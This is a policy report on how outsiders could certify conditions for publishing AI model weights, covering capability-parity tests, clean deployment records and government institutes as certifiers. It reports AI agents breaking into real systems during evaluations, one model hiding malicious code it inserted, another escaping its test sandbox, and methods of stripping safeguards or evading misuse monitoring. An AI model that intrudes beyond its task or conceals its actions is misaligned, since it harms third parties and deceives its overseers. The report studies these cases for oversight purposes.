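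A combined score can also hide large differences between skills. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a graduate-level science test and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, they scored 21.4% and 38.1%. A certifier using the science test would have concluded that GLM-5.2 had caught up, even though Claude Opus 4.8 was far better at writing exploits.

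Epoch AI's four-month figure, published in May 2026, is the average lag in general abilities of the best open models between 1 January and 28 May. Epoch AI warns that it may be too low, partly because leading developers do not always release their most capable models. Its other measurements, collected in *Open-weight models*, include a lag of three months in October 2025 and about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best withheld models of six to seven months earlier. A model withheld from 1 January would be due for release in April on a three-month lag and in August on a seven-month lag.

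Tests of the same open model can even disagree about whether there is a gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November 2026 comparison by the Israeli company A Security, which built web applications with hidden flaws for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The company tested no Anthropic models, and it ran every model inside A Security's own attack software, so the results partly reflect how well each model works with that software.

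In the most recent government evaluation of a Chinese open model, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. Because of the way the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that test, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. In a simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

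The institutes did not state the lag in months, but on these results a certifier could safely have refused to certify that open models had matched the strongest American ones. A closer result would have been harder to judge, because the same model's score on the same test can differ by two or three points between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, compared with the 21.4% that CAISI had reported two weeks earlier.

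The lag may also change while a promise is pending. AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in cyber ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter chip controls and defences against copying could widen the gap to an estimated nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added. A promise tied to that index would need to name the edition, as with a successor condition.

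### Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in July 2026, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion came close to a claim of parity with existing open models. Before the release, anyone could examine those open models, but only the company and the testers it admitted could examine Inkling.

The company first ran its own tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, then on requests for harmful content and misuse of tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company reported results "in line with other open-weight models" for both versions.

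Thinking Machines then gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to elicit dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to whether Inkling was more dangerous than existing open models, since Scale AI and Handshake AI mainly examined how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

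Finally, the company used adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training to find out what a model could do without its safeguards. It trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and hacking tests, where they remained comparable to existing open models. This covers the simplest thing a malicious user would do, but a well-resourced group could also train the model on specialist material to add skills it lacks.

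An outsider still had to take much of this on trust. The company's post gives no scores and does not name the open models used for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the company chose the strongest ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that findings about marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The company does not state a threshold for "material" or "meaningfully". It also chose the testers and summarised their findings.

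Thinking Machines writes that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, "where relevant", did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. It doesn't specify in the post which finding applies to which tester. The difference matters because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The value of a finding of no added risk therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers looked, and the post leaves out how long they had and which methods they used.

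If Thinking Machines had named the open models, the public tests and the scores before release, anyone could have downloaded those models and rerun the tests on them. Only Inkling's own scores would have had to be taken on trust.

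## Checking that a model's deployment record is clean

A clean-record condition is the hardest of the four for outsiders to check, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The developer keeps the logs of customers' conversations with the model, decides which accounts to ban and which abuse to investigate, and writes the incident reports. Outsiders also can't check the record by repeating a test, as they could with a parity result, because it comes from a year of real conversations.

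Victims can't report incidents they don't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed. The Australian government also missed an intrusion in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

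### What the record has to specify

A promise to publish a model's weights after "a year without serious harm" is too vague to certify. It has to specify which harms count, what period and which uses the record covers, how much use is required, and how thoroughly harms must be looked for.

Whether a deployment record is clean can depend on which harms count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research concerned genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, and it could help someone weaken or strengthen a virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists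 intended harm and reports no injuries. These cases leave the record clean if serious harm means casualties, but probably not if it includes substantial help with research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. A workable condition would name events that a certifier can count, such as confirmed intrusions into other people's systems.

The record also has to be specific to one model. Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters for biological requests blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which are among the weakest. The stronger models therefore have cleaner records partly because this user moved to weaker ones. In a third case, the operators of a research platform sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's logs could show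 only part of what the platform's customers did.

A deployment record that covers only customer use would omit the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three intrusions, which happened in the companies' own training or evaluation runs. Those runs are still evidence of what the models do when they can reach the internet.

How thoroughly the developer searched for misuse matters, because misuse in unexamined logs goes unrecorded. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Without this search, Anthropic's record would have looked cleaner. Counts of banned accounts are also ambiguous, because they rise with both better detection and more misuse. They also don't show that the misuse stopped. After Anthropic banned a research platform's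 accounts, the platform's operator regained access within days.

### What a record without incidents can show

Suppose that each use of a model has the same small probability *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. The probability of no incident in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is

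*p* ≤ 3/*n*.

After 100 million uses with no incident, the true rate could still be 3 in 100 million. This assumes that someone would have noticed every incident. If monitoring catches only a share *d* of them, detected incidents occur at the rate *pd*, and the bound becomes

*p* ≤ 3/(*n* × *d*).

If a model has been used 100 million times, monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each incident, and none has been detected, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 10 million. Up to about 30 incidents could therefore have occurred without being detected. If 30 did occur, monitoring would miss them all with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

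A promise that allows no incidents is even harder to certify. Suppose that, before seeing the record, a certifier thinks it equally likely that the period contained no incident or exactly one. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching an incident and finds none, the probability that the record is clean rises only from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 53%. With a 90% chance, it rises to 91%, just enough for a certifier that requires 90% confidence.

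Much therefore depends on *d*, which the logs do not record. A certifier could estimate it by opening ordinary accounts, sending requests modelled on past abuse and counting how many the developer's monitoring flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, detection is about 90% for that kind of abuse. Real abusers may be harder to catch. Anthropic describes a weapons group in northern Yemen that split its work across many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose. The research platform hid its content by using a zero-data-retention service, which does not keep customers' requests, so even a certifier with full confidential access to the logs could not search those conversations afterwards.

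Misuse is likely to concentrate where monitoring is weakest, which lowers *d* further. Suppose that monitoring catches half of the incidents in logged traffic and none in unlogged traffic, and that a tenth of traffic is unlogged. Then *d* would be 45% if misuse were spread evenly across all traffic, but 10% if 80% of misuse were in unlogged traffic.

The number of uses can also overstate the evidence, because uses are not independent. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude on one project, and counting each as a separate trial would make the record look far more informative than it is. If the 100 million uses came from one million customers, it is safer to set *n* at one million. With perfect detection, the bound is then 3 in a million customers, so if ten million similar people used the model after release, up to 30 could cause an incident.

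Reading a random sample of logs doesn't help much with rare harms. A certifier that reads 100,000 conversations and finds no incidents can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which would allow 3,000 incidents in 100 million conversations. To find rare incidents, the certifier needs to search for suspicious activity. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company found no similar cases involving Australian sites. Software must have done most of a review that size, so the value of the finding depends on how reliably the software recognises an intrusion.

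### How long incidents stay hidden

Even good monitoring can take months to find an incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) shows how this happened with the Medicare portal, using a timeline drawn from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into the Medicare portal, where it retrieved non-public data and read parts of internal program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

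| | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | From April 2026 |
| Developer finds it | 11 August | 24 July |
| Developer notifies those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public learns of it | 24 September | 30 July |

The discovery lag, the time between an incident and the day the developer or the public learns of it, was 54 days for OpenAI and 98 for the Australian public. The longest delay came first, because OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of agent training and evaluation runs. Government delays then added to the public's wait. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

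Anthropic had also held the evidence for months without knowing it. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and identified all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, about one in 23,500. Anthropic says that more thorough review of transcripts or network logs and real-time monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. A certifier who read all of the company's incident reports on 1 July would have found nothing about these breaches.

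A certifier needs to search the underlying logs as well as the developer's incident file, and to wait after the period ends before certifying it. Suppose a record covers 180 days, incidents are spread evenly, and each takes 54 days to surface. A certifier who signed on the last day would miss every incident from the final 54 days, or 30% of the total. One who relied on public disclosures with a 98-day lag would miss 54%.

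Lags can shrink as monitoring improves. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government about another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. A developer that wants a short waiting period could justify it by publishing its past lags.

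### What developers have to report

OpenAI and Anthropic conceded before Australia's parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. California, New York and the European Union impose reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Deadline | What the public gets |
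|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A yearly report from the supervising office |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | No routine publication |

These duties would give a certifier less material than the table suggests, because they cover only severe events. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or its weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not count. New York's law is similar. The EU's covers more, including serious harm to property and serious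 disruption of critical infrastructure, but copying some health statistics may not qualify there either.

The deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report. They would shorten the 30 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia, but not the 54 days before it learned of the incident.

A private certifier would not normally see the reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, and an anonymised summary cannot show that a particular model's record is clean. The developer can still give the certifier copies of its reports, or declare in writing that it filed none. SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the certifier some reason to trust such a declaration about the most serious harms.

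Australia may go further, as its government has accepted recommendations for mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. According to ČT24, a new regulator would also independently evaluate models and could impose heavy penalties. Mandatory reporting could cover a breach like Medicare's even if it caused no casualties, although Infobae notes that the announcement gives no deadlines and does not define when a model is out of control. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) also proposes that governments require developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis.

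### GPT-2's staged release

The best-documented release that relied on a clean record is OpenAI's publication of GPT-2, an early model that writes text. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

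*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. The company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials. It found people discussing misuse, mostly soon after the February announcement, and a few explicit public plans for it, but no direct misuse in public forums and no clear sharing of malicious code. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and cited this, its discussions with outside researchers and the model's beneficial uses as grounds for publishing the larger versions.

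Four universities and research centres also studied GPT-2 under partnership agreements:

- Cornell University tested whether people believed its text. They rated selected fake news samples from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and found that it could produce substantively consistent text in each ideology.
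- The University of Oregon examined the model's biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its text after further training.

This work tested what the model could do and how people responded to it. The evidence about actual misuse came from OpenAI's own monitoring, so the partners could not certify the deployment record, even though they were independent experts with access to the model.

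Outsiders could have repeated the forum searches if OpenAI had published the list of sites, the search terms and the dates. People had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, whose operators could have looked for abuse on their own platforms. State-backed groups were harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not rule out misuse by such groups, and suggest that governments and specialist security companies are better equipped to track them. By the formula above, *d* was probably close to zero for the most capable attackers.

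*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends auditing models during a staged release and having a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access. In an ordinary staged release, the developer decides, and auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Such a board might help verify that a deployment record is clean, but it would also need the power to choose what the auditors look for, including misuse outside the developer's view.

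The GPT-2 record had another weakness as evidence for the final release. OpenAI had looked for misuse of the smaller versions, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version was not yet available to download. A developer can avoid this problem by selling access to the exact model it plans to publish, but then the weights have to stay private for the whole period. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering access online.

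### Records made behind safeguards

The main objection to a clean-record condition is that the record comes from a model deployed with filters, monitoring and the threat of a ban, all of which release removes. People also strip the trained refusals out of open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a Hugging Face search for "abliterated", the usual word for models altered this way, returns more than 8,000 models.

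Anthropic's three incidents support the objection. The models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used with the public versions, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems and continued after recognising that they were real. A record of only customers' use of Opus 4.7 could therefore show no such intrusions, even though the same model carried them out without those safeguards.

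The record of a supervised deployment still provides evidence about how the model behaves and, through refused requests, about demand for misuse. If one developer's filters blocked 2,000 requests for help with dangerous pathogens in a year and another's blocked three, both records might show no harm, but the first model would face many more attempts after release. The certifier should therefore count attempts as well as harms. That count is a minimum, because some people never ask if they expect a refusal or a ban. Open weights may attract them because no company will see what they do.

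The reply is stronger for the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without being asked to, while researching medical spending, a task an ordinary user might set. People who download weights for ordinary work may never try to remove the refusals, so what the model does unprompted in supervised use is relevant to them. Filters can still hide some of that behaviour, so the developer could rerun a sample of typical tasks with the filters off, in an environment sealed from the internet, and count how often the model attempts something the filters had been stopping.

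The objection is persuasive about deliberate misuse, and a certifier should not treat a clean record under supervision as evidence that malicious users will do little harm with the weights. A bad record under supervision is more informative, because if people cause serious harm with a model despite filters, monitoring and bans, they can probably do so more easily without them. Since a clean record may depend on the safeguards, its certificate should state which ones were running, how many attempts they blocked, and what the model did when they were off.

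## Government AI institutes as certifiers

Government institutes have published some of the most careful comparisons of open and withheld models, so they are obvious candidates to certify that a parity condition has been met. Governments also run intelligence services, which may see misuse that companies cannot. The main candidates are CAISI in the United States, AISI in Britain and the European Commission's AI Office. Each evaluates models or can order an evaluation, but none certifies them, so certifying that a developer has met its own release condition would be a new task.

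### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such agreements can give it good access, including to the unfiltered versions of American models that it compared with GLM-5.2. But a developer can withdraw at any time, for instance after an unwelcome result.

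CAISI is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP report from November 2026, gives its budget as $10 million a year. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, gives it as $15 million and calls on Congress to provide at least $100 million.

The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. AP reports that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

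Two other changes matter more for certification. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials also told AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics told AP that officials could now alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Either way, CAISI could not certify anything to the public without publishing, because outsiders cannot rely on findings they never see.

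### AISI

AISI has more money than CAISI but no more legal power. AP puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and developers give it access by agreement. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it said that the institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe".

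That disclaimer would not stop AISI from certifying a parity condition, because certifying that models score equally does not certify that they are safe. AISI's July 2026 comparison already estimated how far open models lag. To certify parity, AISI would have to test the specific withheld model, apply the margin stated in the promise, and accept that its result might trigger a release.

AISI has published findings that embarrass the companies it depends on for access. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an AISI report on agents built on closed models from two leading American developers. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. This is some evidence that relying on voluntary access has not made AISI timid, though a developer might be less tolerant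 of a finding that obliged it to publish its weights.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position, because it enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

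The Act gives the Office these powers to check compliance and investigate serious risks. It doesn't require approval before a release, and the Office doesn't issue a certificate when it finds nothing wrong with a general-purpose model. The Office has little authority over a model that a developer uses only internally outside Europe.

For a clean-record condition, the Office might still be the best placed of the three. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it, and it can demand documents when a report looks incomplete. Because it would have to protect their trade secrets, it could probably publish its conclusion more easily than the evidence. Member states remain largely responsible for national security, and the Office has no intelligence service to ask about misuse by other governments.

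### The American review of August 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that moved the US government toward more regular review of new models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

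The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not disclose the text, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials briefed AI companies privately the next day, and most public information about the framework comes from leaks. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* describes a review of cyber capabilities before release, limited to closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. It is less certain that CAISI administers the review, because the source for that claim, *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026), appears to be machine-written.

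Several outlets reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models, including in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Accounts differ on which open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for those made by American companies, while MacCarthy believes that it also covers Chinese ones. People outside the briefings cannot settle this without the framework's text.

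The uncertainty is greatest for a withheld model whose developer has promised to publish the weights. The review would cover the model because it is closed today, but the planned release might exempt it. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 was closed, and during a cybersecurity test it reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to release the weights of version 1.2. If that plan alone exempts a model, a developer could avoid review with a loosely worded promise that commits it to little.

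CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework's text in September, and that a coalition from left and right was asking for its publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the companies that might one day need an exemption knew least about its terms.

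Later steps have moved responsibility towards the companies. In the White House accord of 29 September, six of them agreed to work with independent auditors. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies, their boards and their auditors are responsible for all the milestones that CNA lists. In AP's report, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems or hiring outside evaluators.

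### Should the review cover open weights?

In its 2024 *Recommendations*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence either to justify restricting models with widely available weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. It advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are widely released, and to publish the results as far as possible. It also proposed tracking the lag between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway". The 2026 framework reportedly follows neither of NTIA's recommendations on testing, since it leaves out open weights and its text is unpublished.

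A coalition of more than 200 organisations published a letter supporting open weights in July 2026, shortly before the White House finished the framework. Signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights make AI cheaper and more competitive and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a company might miss in a closed one. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition and "premature restrictions".

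MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but he does not think this justifies exempting them from review. Open models can misbehave in ordinary use, as closed ones can. Researchers reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. In his view, developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they later make a business decision to publish the weights.

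The usual objection is that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a review would approve a version that malicious users never run. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. However, the owner of a closed model can cut off a customer who does so. A better answer is that the review reportedly measures cyber capabilities. Such a test does not depend on the safeguards, and a tester can remove them first, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. The objection therefore weakens a review of refusals much more than a review of capabilities.

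Another reason for the exclusion, Tech Brew suggests, is that the government wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that the administration is looking for ways to build up American open source. The motive is coherent, but it has nothing to do with how dangerous the models are.

Both sides could accept some testing. The signatories favour red-teaming and rigorous evaluation, and Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that concerns about cybersecurity should apply to AI generally and not to one type of model. Taken literally, that principle counts against exempting open models as well as against placing special restrictions on them. The two sides disagree more about what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy wants the government to ban it and enforce the ban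 through cloud companies and hosting sites such as Hugging Face. His opponents answer that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans. Testing before publication avoids most of this dispute, because only the developer has the file at that point.

### Evaluations that cannot stop a release

Several proposals would make government evaluation compulsory. They differ in whether the evaluator can prevent a release.

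| Scheme | Must developers submit? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | The order creates no licensing power |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Yes | No, and the developer may ship if the review runs late |
| Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, and it can reverse a deployment |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Yes | In part: the developer must generally follow the recommendations, but may deploy if the government misses its deadline |

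*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies the difficulty with the central requirement of OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI would have to evaluate each leading model before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. The requirement therefore constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

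Khan counts roughly five leading American developers. Suppose all five submit a model in the same month, and CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model. Under a 30-day deadline, CAISI could finish two reviews, and the other three models would ship without one. With a 30-day extension, such as the American AI Security Act allows, it could finish four, if nobody submits anything else in the second month. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny would therefore have an incentive to submit its model when the queue is longest.

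Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. Until there is an accepted method, a developer can dispute any result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by AP, says there is no standard process for testing agents even on simple tasks such as booking a flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way that a check of the final result would miss.

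A missed deadline does more damage with open weights than with a hosted model, because the developer can still filter or withdraw a hosted model if a late test goes badly. Anthropic has proposed a power to reverse deployments, but it would not help once the weights are public. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but the order would not affect copies on other people's computers.

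One could reverse the default and require developers to wait for the institute to finish before publishing weights. An understaffed institute would then block releases that meet the conditions by failing to finish its reviews, and a developer that profits from keeping its weights private would have little reason to complain. A release promise could avoid both unverified publication and indefinite delay by naming a second certifier to take over if the institute misses its deadline.

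The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review AI models. Developers would have to submit a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. A model whose weights are released a year after it first went on sale might not get another review, and the earlier one might have covered only the hosted version. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no requirement to check whether developers have met conditions they set for themselves.

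Congress may change these designs. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and audits. The bill relies mainly on private auditors.

### The case for and against a government certifier

A government institute has its own budget, so it does not depend on the developer for fees or future contracts. It also answers, at least in principle, to an elected government, and it can do work that nobody else would pay for, such as repeating a comparison every quarter. Khan thinks that, with so few leading developers, having the government run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

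Governments can also use classified information. Sexton expects an agency to get it more easily than a private company would, and Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Classified information does not help verify a delay condition, but it could help a great deal in verifying a clean record, because an intelligence service may know of an undisclosed attack in which a foreign group used the model. Khan warns, however, that the clearances, data-sharing arrangements and links between agencies do not yet exist in usable form. If a finding rested on secret evidence, the public would also have to take the institute's word in place of the developer's.

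The main objection to government institutes as certifiers is political pressure. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had found the model more dangerous than others. Another company had discovered a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton asks whether a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar capabilities, would have led to a similar order. Even if the directive was justified, a developer could not have predicted it, and a release condition is of little use if its outcome depends on who contacts which officials.

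Industrial policy could bias a certifier towards either error. An administration that wants more American open models has a reason to find that foreign open models have caught up, so that a withheld American model can be released, while one that fears giving China new abilities has a reason to find that they haven't caught up. The current administration shows signs of the first motive, but its successors may have the second. The Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates American policy, has the task of keeping the United States in the lead and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). If CAISI's staff answer to the White House even informally, people abroad have grounds to wonder whose interest a certificate serves.

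Foreign users would have the same doubt about other governments' institutes when they assess models made in their own countries. A French institute certifying that Mistral had met a condition, or a Chinese institute doing the same for Z.ai, would be judging a company that its own government wants to succeed.

### Would a joint finding help?

Several institutes could sign one finding, so that no single government controls the result. CAISI and AISI came close to this in July 2026 with their joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They agreed on a common result, but the hosting arrangement kept both from running their full set of cyber tests, so adding a second institute did not remove that limitation.

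A second institute's certification can add little if the same deception misleads both institutes. Suppose that a condition is as likely as not to hold, and that each institute certifies it 90% of the time when it holds and 10% of the time when it does not. If one institute certifies, the probability that the condition holds rises to 90%. If two certify and their errors are independent, it rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. But if the developer misleads both institutes in 6% of the cases where the condition fails, by giving them the same weak version of the withheld model, the probability is at most 0.81/(0.81 + 0.06), or about 93%. Requiring two certifications also raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 10% to 19% if the errors are independent.

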